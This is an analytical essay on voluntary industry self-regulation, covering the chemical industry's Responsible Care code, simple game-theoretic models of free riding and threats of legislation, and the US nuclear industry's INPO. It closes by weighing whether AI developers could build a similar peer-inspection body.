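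Other members also had more reason to care about accidents than about routine pollution. A big explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry's reputation, while a steady release of solvent may go unnoticed for years. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical company's accident harmed other companies more after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the code began.

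That finding helps explain why companies supported Responsible Care even if it did not make them cleaner. They set it up to protect a shared reputation, and King and Lenox observe that a trade association can do that by changing what people think of the industry without changing how much it pollutes. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran say the code now operates in 60 countries, but its survival is better evidence that it benefits the companies than that it benefits the people who live near them.

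No one has properly tested any part of this explanation. The researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and if the accident study is wrong, there is no difference to explain.

### Did outside auditors help?

Critics had long blamed the code's weak results on the lack of independent checks. By 2002 the association had another reason to change the code, because a company could meet most of its promises by obeying the law. Government rules covered 75 percent of the code's original activities that year, up from 13 percent in 1988.

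The association approved third-party certification in June 2002 and made it compulsory from 2005. Every member had to pass an audit by an accredited outside firm by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. The auditors visited each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants.

Self-selection was less of a problem than usual in studying this change, because the association imposed certification on all its members at about the same time, many years after most of them had joined. Researchers could measure how members' performance changed after 2005 and subtract the change at non-member plants over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

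*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions, on average, under a variety of models. Li and colleagues (2014) cited an early version of this research as showing that certification reduced emissions, but the estimated reduction was no longer significant in a draft revised by December 2013 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

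The accident results are similar. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. The yearly averages below are calculated from the counts in their 2014 paper, which cover a larger sample of 1,460 plants.

| Accidents a year | 1995–2004 | 2005–2010 |
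|---|---|---|
| Member plants | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Non-member plants | 5.9 | 6.0 |

After adjusting for inspections, fines and other factors, Li and colleagues estimated for this larger sample that certification added 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year, with a standard error of 0.28. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.46 fewer accidents to 0.64 more. Member plants had only about 0.8 accidents per 100 plants a year to begin with, so the data are compatible with certification having prevented more than a third of their accidents or having had no effect.

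Chance can easily make single-year estimates misleading. In 2009, when member plants had no accidents, certification appeared to reduce accidents significantly, but the plants had also had none in 2004, the year before certification became compulsory.

The researchers also had no membership data for 2002 to 2004, and the association refused to supply any despite repeated calls and emails. The refusal was odd, because the association had introduced certification partly to increase public confidence. The researchers assumed that companies listed in both 2001 and 2005 had been members throughout, which is probably right for most companies.

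Even a perfect audit might not have changed much, because the certificate did not require any particular level of emissions. A company only had to show that it had a system for setting environmental goals, assessing its progress and meeting them. A company with modest goals and good records could pass while its plants continued to release more than a competitor's.

Certification may work better outside Responsible Care. The program's audits followed the model of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies, Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006), which found that plants with an ISO 14001 certificate cut their pollution more than plants without one. Those plants had chosen to seek certification, however, so the studies had to deal with self-selection, a problem the Responsible Care studies largely avoided. The timing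 of audits may also matter. By 2005 the law covered most of what the code asked for, so auditors who arrived then may have found little left to improve.

Regulators still seem to have given members some credit. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Planned inspections are the only kind that a plant's current performance does not trigger, so the difference probably reflects how regulators viewed the companies. The difference was not large enough to reduce a member's overall chance of an inspection, but members did receive significantly less attention from regulators. If membership does not make a plant cleaner or safer, inspectors have no good reason to inspect members less.

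## Why does cooperation among competitors break down?

When an industry has a single reputation, each company benefits from its competitors' good conduct as well as its own. Companies therefore have a reason to write a code together, but each is then tempted to leave the work to the others. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, treats such a reputation as a commons, like a fishery that no one can be kept from using. After the Bhopal disaster, for example, investors drove down the share prices of other chemical companies as well as Union Carbide's.

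### Ten firms with one reputation

Suppose ten firms of equal size make the same product, and the public cannot tell them apart. Following the industry's code costs a firm 3 a year. Each firm that complies improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth 10, shared equally among all ten firms, so each gets 1. If all ten comply, each firm gains 10, pays 3 and nets 7. If none comply, each gets 0.

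If one firm stops complying while the other nine continue, it saves 3 and loses only 1, its own share of the benefit its compliance created. It ends up with 9 instead of 7.

| Other firms that comply | Payoff if this firm complies | Payoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 |

A firm gets 2 more by ignoring the code, whatever the other firms do. If all ten managers reason this way, every firm gets 0 when it could have had 7. This can happen even when the managers are honest and well informed.

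The outcome can change if the firms differ in size. A firm that receives 40 percent of the benefit gets back 4 from its own compliance, more than the 3 it pays, so it will comply even if nobody else does. Lenox thinks Dow and DuPont kept supporting Responsible Care for a similar reason, since they had more to lose than most if the programme collapsed. But a large firm usually pays more to comply, so size alone does not guarantee that it will.

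### Penalties and who can impose them

One remedy is to fine firms that break the code. If inspectors catch a cheating firm with probability *q* and the fine is *F*, the firm expects to lose *qF*. Cheating is no longer profitable if *qF* is at least 2, the gain from cheating. If inspectors catch half of all cheats each year, a fine of 4 is enough. If they catch one in fifty, the fine has to be 100, or about fourteen years of a firm's earnings under full cooperation.

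Lenox gives examples of communities that punished cheats. Some New England lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of people who overfished, and Maghribi merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean ostracised traders who broke their commercial code. Modern companies cannot destroy a competitor's property, and antitrust law limits their power to boycott one. In *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, Pitofsky warned that US courts and enforcement authorities would not accept "self-regulation" designed to shut out innovative rivals, but also thought they should not interpret the law so rigidly that it blocked well-meant schemes.

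In practice, the heaviest penalty a trade association can impose is usually expulsion, and a firm that expects a fine can resign first. Associations also depend on members' fees, so they are reluctant to drive members away.

A penalty for breaking a promise also does little good if the promise was modest. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) tested pledges, financial penalties and peer evaluation, separately and together. Participants who made pledges proposed their own emissions targets and approved them by majority vote, and in some versions they lost money if they missed their targets. The agreements did not reduce emissions, and one possible reason is that the targets were easy.

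### Benefits that only members receive

An industry can also reward firms that comply. In the ten-firm example, a club benefit worth at least 2 a year to each complying firm would cancel out the gain from cheating.

In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski built a theory of voluntary programmes on this idea, starting from the economist James Buchanan's 1965 work on clubs. Members of a golf club pay a fee to use a course that is closed to everyone else. In what Prakash and Potoski call a "green club", members mainly have to meet an environmental standard. In return, they can use the club's good name, which outsiders cannot. One member's use of the name does not leave less for the others.

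Suppose the ten firms create a label that brings each member orders worth 2.5 a year from customers who want a responsible supplier. A member that complies gives up the 2 it could gain by cheating and gets 2.5 in return. But if nobody checks, it can keep the label, skip the work and gain both amounts. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, therefore say a club needs "swords" (outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions) as well as standards. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a comparison of more than 400 programmes worldwide, also concluded that weak monitoring and enforcement let members shirk even when the standards are strong.

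Customers may also fail to reward companies for joining a programme. A shopper who buys a cleaner product pays all of the extra cost but gets only a tiny share of the cleaner air, so shoppers have a reason to free ride on one another. Potoski and Prakash think labels do better when the buyer also benefits personally, such as through the lower electricity bills from an Energy Star appliance. Investors may punish companies that stay out of a programme without rewarding those that join. Companies then join to avoid blame, and their managers find it hard to justify spending much on membership.

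According to the participation paradox, a stricter standard may make a scheme's label more valuable but reduce the scheme's membership. A larger membership makes the label better known, but if every firm in the industry belongs, customers can no longer use the label to identify the better firms. The LEED programme for green buildings deals with this by awarding four grades, from certified to platinum, so that builders can choose how much to do.

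The people who run a club can also change its rules later. They might quietly relax the standard once the label has a good reputation, because customers are slow to notice. Or they might tighten it after firms have spent money complying and can't easily leave. According to Potoski and Prakash, ISO guards against both by changing a standard only if two thirds of the members that helped develop it and three quarters of all members voting approve.

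Prakash and Potoski tested the theory on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. They found that American plants that joined cut their pollution and spent less time in breach of environmental law than they would have otherwise. The standard appealed most to plants with middling records. This is encouraging because most plants are in that group, and because a club that attracts only the best performers has little to improve.

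### Which firms join a lax scheme

A club that doesn't check its members' practices is open to adverse selection. Suppose membership costs 1 in fees and paperwork, and its main value is that a firm can tell a court or a regulator that it followed the industry's accepted practices. That might be worth 5 to a firm with leaking tanks and 0.5 to a firm with sound ones, so only the firm with leaking tanks will join.

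The problem can get worse over time. Once outsiders notice who the members are, clean firms have another reason to stay away. Lenox suggests that some small, clean companies might have damaged their reputations by joining Responsible Care. Lenox also describes moral hazard, in which firms take less care after joining because membership protects them from some of the consequences of carelessness.

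In 2003 Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. In at least one programme, more polluting firms were more likely to join (adverse selection), while in another, cleaner firms were. Lenox recounts that only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that did not comply. Four programmes are far too few to establish that expulsion made the difference, and Lenox calls the explanation speculation.

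According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, the National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members buy chemicals from manufacturers and resell them, suspended and expelled members to enforce the code it adopted in 1991. It suspended several companies that missed the first self-assessment deadline, though all of them later met its requirements and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies that would not take part in an outside firm's review of their environmental policies. It expelled nine more after voting in 1998 to require on-site audits. The manufacturers' association, which ran Responsible Care, had not expelled any members.

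The distributors' association could be strict because membership was valuable. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products, and each manufacturer did this in its own way. Distributors wanted one audit that every manufacturer would accept. A distributor that could not satisfy its suppliers risked losing them, whereas a manufacturer that left its own association lost much less. Expulsions may therefore be a sign that an association offers its members something valuable, as well as a way of keeping out bad members. However, the association refused to name the companies it had expelled, so the public could not hold the expulsions against them.

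Potoski and Prakash point out that dirty firms have the most room to improve, so a scheme that recruits them and changes what they do could achieve more than one full of firms that already perform well. Attracting dirty firms does harm when they can join without changing anything.

### Firms that deal with each other every year

Firms in the same industry usually deal with each other for many years, so each can make its own compliance depend on everyone else's. Suppose all ten firms follow the code until one cheats, and then all stop for good. The firm that cheats gets 9 that year instead of 7, then nothing in later years.

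Let *d* be the value a firm places today on one unit of income next year. Complying every year is worth 7 + 7*d* + 7*d*² + …, which adds up to 7/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth 9. Complying is at least as good if

7/(1 − *d*) ≥ 9, so *d* ≥ 2/9

A firm that values next year's income at only a quarter of this year's would therefore comply, which makes cooperation look easy.

Cooperation is much harder to sustain if firms cannot see what the others are doing. If the others take *n* years to discover cheating, the condition becomes *dⁿ* ≥ 2/9, so *d* has to be at least 0.74 with a five-year delay and at least 0.86 with a ten-year delay. For example, competitors can't easily tell whether a plant has skipped its safety training, though they can look up its toxic emissions in a public register.

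A large one-time prize has a similar effect. If cheating this year would bring in 70 instead of 9, *d* has to be at least 0.9. A firm racing a rival to market, as AI developers do, may face a prize like that.

The threat to abandon the code may not be believable either. If one firm cheats, the other nine still net 6 each by carrying on, but would get 0 if they all stopped. The cheat can therefore expect them to carry on, and so can the next firm to cheat. But the code can survive once only four firms are left, each netting 1. If one of the four leaves, the remaining three will only break even and have no reason to continue, so the firm that leaves cannot count on a free ride. The four may go on for years while the other six get 4 each without contributing.

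Economists have found similar groups in more formal models. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry that must meet a joint target or pay an emissions tax, and shows that some firms have an incentive to take part even though others free ride. Lenox says research on Responsible Care found evidence of such a group. Free riding can therefore keep a scheme small without ending it. In the example, the four firms keep the code going but deliver 40 percent of what it could achieve.

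### How much effort a threat can buy

An industry may also value a code because it helps avoid a law. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models agreements between polluters and a regulator under the threat of legislation. In the simplest form of the model, if the law would cost the industry *C* and has a probability *p* of passing, the industry will accept voluntary effort that costs up to *p* × *C*. If *C* is 100, a fall in *p* from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers that limit from 50 to 10.

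The government also has a minimum cut it should accept. Suppose the law would cut pollution by 60 tonnes, and the industry could make voluntary cuts at a cost of 1 per tonne because it can choose the cheapest methods. When *p*, the chance that the law passes, is 0.5, the government can expect 30 tonnes from trying to pass it, so it should accept any agreement that delivers more than that. The industry will agree to up to 50 tonnes, so a deal is possible anywhere between 30 and 50. When *p* is 0.1, the government should accept anything above 6 tonnes, and the industry will offer no more than 10.

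Segerson and Miceli showed that when a regulator deals with a single firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. Its effect on pollution depends on how likely a law is, and when a law is unlikely, the agreement is much less ambitious. A signed agreement is therefore no evidence that the threat of a law was serious. With several firms, free riding makes an agreement less likely.

In the ten-firm example, full compliance costs 30 a year in total. If the code's only benefit is to prevent a law that would cost 100, and full compliance would certainly prevent it, the code is worth having when *p* is above 0.3. When *p* is 0.5, the firms share an interest in the code, and fines or labels can help them overcome free riding. When *p* is 0.1, the code costs three times what it is worth to them. They would want to drop it even if nobody could cheat, and would have no reason to pay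 for audits or agree to fines.

This helps to explain why schemes launched in a crisis often decay. After a disaster, the public is angry, legislators are drafting bills, and *p* is high, so companies can sincerely promise a great deal. A few years later, the public has moved on, *p* has fallen, and keeping those promises is no longer worth the cost. Resigning would attract attention, but quietly doing less probably would not, so effort is likely to fall well before membership does. Companies may keep using equipment they have already bought, but they have to pay for training, inspections and reports every year.

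The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe *p* directly. Companies may also misjudge it, or keep up good habits after the threat has gone.

### Early and late joiners in the Climate Challenge

The Climate Challenge, a voluntary American programme, allows a partial test. In 1993 President Clinton announced a plan to return US greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration was considering tradable emission credits. Electricity companies feared new rules, so they negotiated the programme with the Department of Energy. Both sides were open about its purpose. The department said on its website that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation".

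Each company set its own commitments for 2000 and reported on them every year. Companies faced no penalty for missing their commitments and could leave at any time. By 2000 they had signed 124 agreements, which covered about 60 percent of the electricity industry's 1990 generation and carbon emissions.

*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) studied 132 large investor-owned utilities. Sixty-two helped negotiate the agreement's rules and joined at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later, and 49 never did. Because the companies chose whether to join, the study first estimated how likely each one was to join early, late or not at all, given its circumstances. It then used those probabilities to explain each company's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

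They found no significant difference between participants as a whole and non-participants. Early joiners did significantly better than non-participants, but late joiners did not.

The early joiners were under more pressure. Members of Congress from their states voted for environmental measures more often, and the companies spent more on dealing with regulators. They were also more likely to belong to the trade association and to be among the largest sellers in their state. This fits the threat model, in which firms do more when they have more to fear from a law.

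The late joiners look more like a case of adverse selection. They had invested less in air pollution controls than both the early joiners and the companies that stayed out. By the time they joined, membership offered some protection from criticism. Nine months after the ceremony, a non-profit group had put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. In October 1996 the department announced that participants had already promised cuts equal to almost half of what the United States had pledged internationally. A company that joined after that could reasonably assume the programme would look successful whatever the company itself did.

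The early joiners also had reasons to put up with these companies. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that the early joiners needed a long list of members to keep the programme going, and that it might have collapsed if they had left.

The evidence for the early joiners' success is weaker than it looks. The statistical model did not include each company's emissions before the programme, so the early joiners may have been cleaner from the start. With only 21 late joiners, the study could also have missed a moderate effect among them. It compared pressure between states but did not follow the national threat of regulation over time, so it supports the link between threat and effort better than the claim that schemes decay when the threat fades.

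### When a voluntary scheme keeps the law away

So far we have treated *p* as outside an industry's control, but the electricity companies were trying to change it. If a voluntary scheme persuades legislators that they don't need to act, it lowers *p*, and the harm from delaying the law may outweigh the good the scheme does directly.

In the earlier example, the law would cost the industry 100 and cut pollution by 60 tonnes, and *p* is 0.5. If the industry spends 10 on a well-publicised scheme that cuts 10 tonnes and lowers *p* to 0.2, its expected cost falls from 50 to no more than 30. The expected cut in pollution also falls, from 30 tonnes to 20, because there is now a 20 percent chance of cutting 60 tonnes and an 80 percent chance of cutting 10. The environment would be worse off even if every member kept its promise and a comparison with firms outside the scheme showed a real improvement.

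A government can avoid this if it bargains openly and demands at least as much as it could expect to achieve through legislation. In 1995 Germany's main industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent from their 1990 level by 2005, and the government indicated in return that it would not introduce an energy tax. But once a government has ruled out a tax, companies have less reason to keep their promise. The government needs a believable way to revive the tax plan, such as a fixed date for reviewing the results.

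The opposite explanation is that governments adopt weak voluntary schemes because they cannot pass a law. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled programmes that offer companies a little technical help and good publicity, and argued that governments may turn to them when political opposition makes an environmental tax impossible. In that case *p*, the chance of a law, was close to zero before the scheme began, so even a small improvement is a gain. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside because both predict a weak scheme and no law. The Climate Challenge could be an example of either.

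Potoski and Prakash doubt that most schemes exist to head off regulation, though they accept that some do. That motive does not explain why campaign groups that are often critical of companies set up their own schemes. In forestry, campaigners who thought the law too weak created the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies well-managed forests. The American forest and paper industry responded with its own programme, and later made it stricter when campaigners attacked it. The pressure there came from a rival label, so it did not depend on legislators' continued interest.

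## How has the US nuclear industry's self-policing body lasted since 1979?

American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to inspect one another's nuclear plants. No law requires them to belong, but every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). A utility that left could lose its insurance, and INPO works alongside a government regulator that can shut plants down.

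### The danger that utilities shared

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The following month eight senior utility executives formed a committee to direct the industry's response, according to the National Academies. Zack Pate, who became president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident, recalls in *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis* that a presidential commission called for strict government standards that autumn but did not think obeying them would be enough to guarantee safety. The commission told the industry to set and police its own standards as well.

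*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a study based on more than a hundred interviews, reports that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The accident showed utilities that they shared a reputation, and that a careful company could lose its business because of a careless one in another state. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) counts 100 cancelled plants and 32 years without a new licence after the accident, though high costs and weak demand for electricity also stopped many of those projects.

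The utilities already had a financial reason to watch one another. Since 1975 the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, had required every operator to contribute if another operator's accident cost more than that operator's insurance would cover. Reddy, in an essay on liability for AI, argues that this gave operators a strong incentive to monitor their peers, and cites INPO as an example. But the rule had been in force for four years before they created INPO. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that operators had to pay only after an accident. The prospect of paying does not seem to have been enough to make them set up INPO until an accident had happened.

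### From the control room to the chief executives

INPO's standards can be quite general. One objective from 1985 said that managers should monitor and assess plant activities to improve the plant's operation, according to inspection notes that the utility executive John Austin (1988) sent to the regulator. This is hardly more precise than the chemical industry's Responsible Care code, but INPO sends people who have run reactors to judge whether a plant meets the standard.

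The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO after the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, to see whether the oil industry could copy it. At the time, 26 utilities operated 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. An inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing their report. For example, they watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at how the plant dealt with problems that its own staff had found.

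INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. It gave the detailed results only to the utility's chief executive and the site's managers. It shared useful lessons with other plants without naming the site.

Once a year INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, another 40 to 50 percent got a 2, and only 10 to 15 percent, which would be seven to ten sites, got a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it to the others at that meeting. At a larger dinner INPO congratulated the sites with a 1 and did not mention the rest. Executives from other companies often offered to lend staff to a struggling plant, since an accident there might hurt all their companies.

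Utilities also pay less to insure sites with good grades. The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), is owned jointly by the utilities and covers damage to their plants and the cost of lost power. A utility that leaves INPO must show NEIL how it will arrange equally good oversight, and by 2011 none had tried. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, thinks it would be nearly impossible to insure a US plant outside INPO. Utilities therefore have little practical choice about membership, although the law does not require it.

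Membership may also save utilities money. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that restarting a plant after even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. The fees would therefore pay for themselves if INPO prevented one shutdown per reactor every ten years. This estimate omits plant staff's time on inspections and combines figures from sixteen years apart, but it may help explain why utilities have kept paying long after public anger about Three Mile Island faded.

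The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), does its own inspections. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants.

### Three years of warnings at Peach Bottom

The most famous test of INPO's influence came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. Pate described the history in a letter dated 11 January 1988, and Austin, the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC.

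In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining and told the company's two top executives they were worried about supervision, accountability and "culture". They returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a 5. Managers reacted so defensively that Pate wrote a special letter to the chief executive, James Everett. In April 1986 INPO sent another team, and Pate met the two executives privately. The NRC had already fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984, and its chairman also met Everett privately in November 1986.

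The company responded by drawing up improvement programmes in 1985 and 1986 and then reorganising its nuclear management. INPO saw some progress in October 1986 and raised the grade to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on shift. The oil spill commission suggests that INPO's concerns prompted this order, but Pate, in his letter, credited six engineers from General Electric. The company that ran the plant had hired them to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers complained to the plant company's managers without success, then went to the NRC. INPO had correctly identified the plant as badly run, but its inspectors, on a short visit, had not discovered the sleeping, which the engineers found out about by being there on every shift.

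Gentle pressure probably failed mainly because the company's leaders did not accept that they were the problem. They blamed the staff at Peach Bottom and said that their other nuclear plant, Limerick, was doing well. Pate thought the fault lay at head office. The grades were also confidential, so shareholders and neighbours could not add to the pressure. Peach Bottom ran for almost fifteen months after it first received a grade of 5, although the oil spill commission says that a 5 triggers a shutdown.

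Even the shutdown did not change the executives' minds at once. In October 1987 INPO presented another bad evaluation, and Everett asked why the inspectors were raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the chief operating officer at first refused to let INPO see the company's interviews with its staff. When INPO read them, it found reports of video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and of one time when everyone there was asleep.

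Pate then bypassed the company's executives and addressed the January letter to a committee of its board. Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and complained that the company had removed the plant manager and several operators but had apparently held nobody at head office responsible. Pate also asked the company to give copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

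Austin sent the NRC its copy on 29 January and wrote in the covering letter that Pate had raised no new substantive issues. According to the watchdog group TMIA (2019), Austin resigned on 3 February, after the criticism became public. The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) records that in March the company named a new president and announced that Everett would retire in April.

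*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites Rees for the claim that INPO got the executives fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC. But Pate had openly asked the company to hand the letter over, so "leaking" seems the wrong word. It is also hard to know how much the letter achieved on its own, because by then the reactors had been shut for nine months and the NRC's commissioners had rejected the company's explanation in a public meeting. INPO's authority still grew, because other utilities saw that ignoring it could cost executives their jobs.

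### Did INPO make nuclear power safer?

American nuclear plants have far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s and run more efficiently. The oil spill commission also reports a sixfold fall in what it calls "collective radiation accident rates". According to Camacho, a 1998 modelling study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

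Nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Economists could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, but every nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. Comparing the years before and after 1979 doesn't isolate INPO's effect either, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Even without INPO, utilities would have wanted fewer shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing.

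The lack of another meltdown is weaker evidence of improved safety than it looks. By Wallace's count, American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) before Three Mile Island without a major accident. Since then, roughly 100 reactors have run for about four decades, adding some 4,000 reactor-years with no meltdowns. If the risk had never changed, the one accident in those 4,400 reactor-years would have had about a 9 percent chance of falling in the first 400. That is fairly unlikely, so the risk has probably fallen, but one accident is too little data to tell by how much.

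Rees gives INPO much of the credit for the industry's transformation. His interviews are good evidence that INPO changed how managers thought and whom they listened to, but they are less useful for estimating how many accidents it prevented.

### Secrecy, and the corrosion at Davis-Besse

INPO's critics object that the public cannot see its grades. People living near Peach Bottom could not know in 1986 that the industry's own inspectors had put the plant in their lowest category. INPO's defenders reply that managers and staff are more candid when inspectors keep what they learn private. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists confidentiality among the reasons its system of accountability works. Their argument resembles the one for NASA's confidential reports from pilots, except that INPO knows which plant has the problem and can keep pressing the plant to fix it.

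Secrecy can also protect an industry's shared reputation at the public's expense. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer of its reactor, embarrassing information about both companies started to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, and the case ended abruptly.

In the 1990s the campaign group Public Citizen compared INPO's evaluations with those of the regulator, the NRC, and suggested that they were inconsistent. The NRC replied in 1994 that the two differed in scope and detail but substantially agreed in their overall assessment of Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. That agreement became less reassuring in 2002, when workers at Davis-Besse found that boric acid had eaten a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. According to *Rapid Regulator Response* (Lochbaum, 2016), the damage had built up over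 several years and reduced safety margins more than any event since Three Mile Island. In April 2002, on the same day it reported the damage, the NRC announced that it rated Davis-Besse among the country's best-performing plants.

The NRC's investigators concluded that the damage at Davis-Besse was preventable, and that the NRC, the owner and the wider industry had all failed to follow up relevant experience at other plants, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. *Davis Besse Assignment*, a teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare, says instead that nobody had appreciated that this kind of corrosion was possible. INPO's defenders can fairly point out that the regulator missed the problem too, but passing on experience from other plants is one of INPO's main jobs, so Davis-Besse counts against the system in an area where it should have been strong.

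INPO later wrote a confidential report that blamed the damage on putting production ahead of safety, and warned utilities that the problem might be more widespread. The public learned of the report because someone leaked it to the New York Times (Ideastream Public Media, 2002).

The Union of Concerned Scientists, another critic, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Most of INPO's board members are also utility executives. At Peach Bottom, Pate still demanded changes in a member company's top management, but only after the NRC had shut the plant.

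INPO's dependence on the NRC may matter more in the next few years. The NRC plans to reduce its inspections, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But a constant threat of tighter regulation is crucial to keeping INPO effective, according to research cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. If so, the NRC could weaken INPO by relying on it too much.

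### Could AI companies copy it?

Several features of nuclear power made INPO easier to create than a similar body in another industry. There were few operators, and in 1979 most were regulated monopolies that sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by showing a problem to an engineer from another utility. Their plants stayed in one place and used few designs. The operators had all just watched the same accident, and none could run a reactor without a federal licence.

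The oil spill commission thought the oil industry could adapt INPO's model, but warned that oil companies were more varied and had more commercial secrets to protect. It also insisted that a new safety body stay separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, which makes its criticism of a plant easier to believe.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many such comparisons concern weapons and treaties. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology whose spread governments are unlikely to control in the same way. This objection applies less to copying INPO, which tries to improve how companies operate, not to stop others from getting the technology.

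*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons from voluntary safety measures in nuclear power and four from aviation. It applies these lessons to groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and argues that such groups can use companies' expertise to reduce risks without overburdening them.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes the most detailed case for comparing AI developers to nuclear utilities. AI developers share a reputation, as the utilities did, so each has a reason to care what the others do. But even if ten developers all mean well, when each judges independently whether a model is safe to release, the most optimistic will release first and is also the most likely to be wrong. The companies therefore need some way to share information and restrain one another. The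 Frontier Model Forum might grow into a body that does this, but it has "a very long way to go".

Competition is the biggest obstacle to an INPO for AI. A developer would have to let a rival's engineers study its systems for weeks, then hear its weaknesses described in front of the rival's chief executive. Antitrust law might also be an obstacle. Inspectors would have less to base their judgments on, because standards for AI are still changing and no company has more than a few years' experience with the most advanced systems.

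It is also unclear whether an industry will police itself before a disaster. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* uses INPO as evidence that a safety culture can come before regulation. This is a strange example, because INPO was founded after a partial meltdown, when the NRC already existed.

Nuclear start-ups, which have no shared accident behind them, so far seem less eager to join INPO than the utilities were. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a US government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics told Camacho that it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Others said they might join, and INPO was in talks with a dozen more companies. Many of these companies have not built anything yet, so they may change their minds when they need insurance.

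These difficulties have led some writers to propose a body with more formal powers. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of overseeing AI models in use, rates self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest of four arrangements, but says an industry group with accredited laboratories and independent auditors could do better. One of several options RAND describes is an industry-led group that would certify AI companies' security. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) prefers a model from finance, in which the industry writes binding rules under government supervision.

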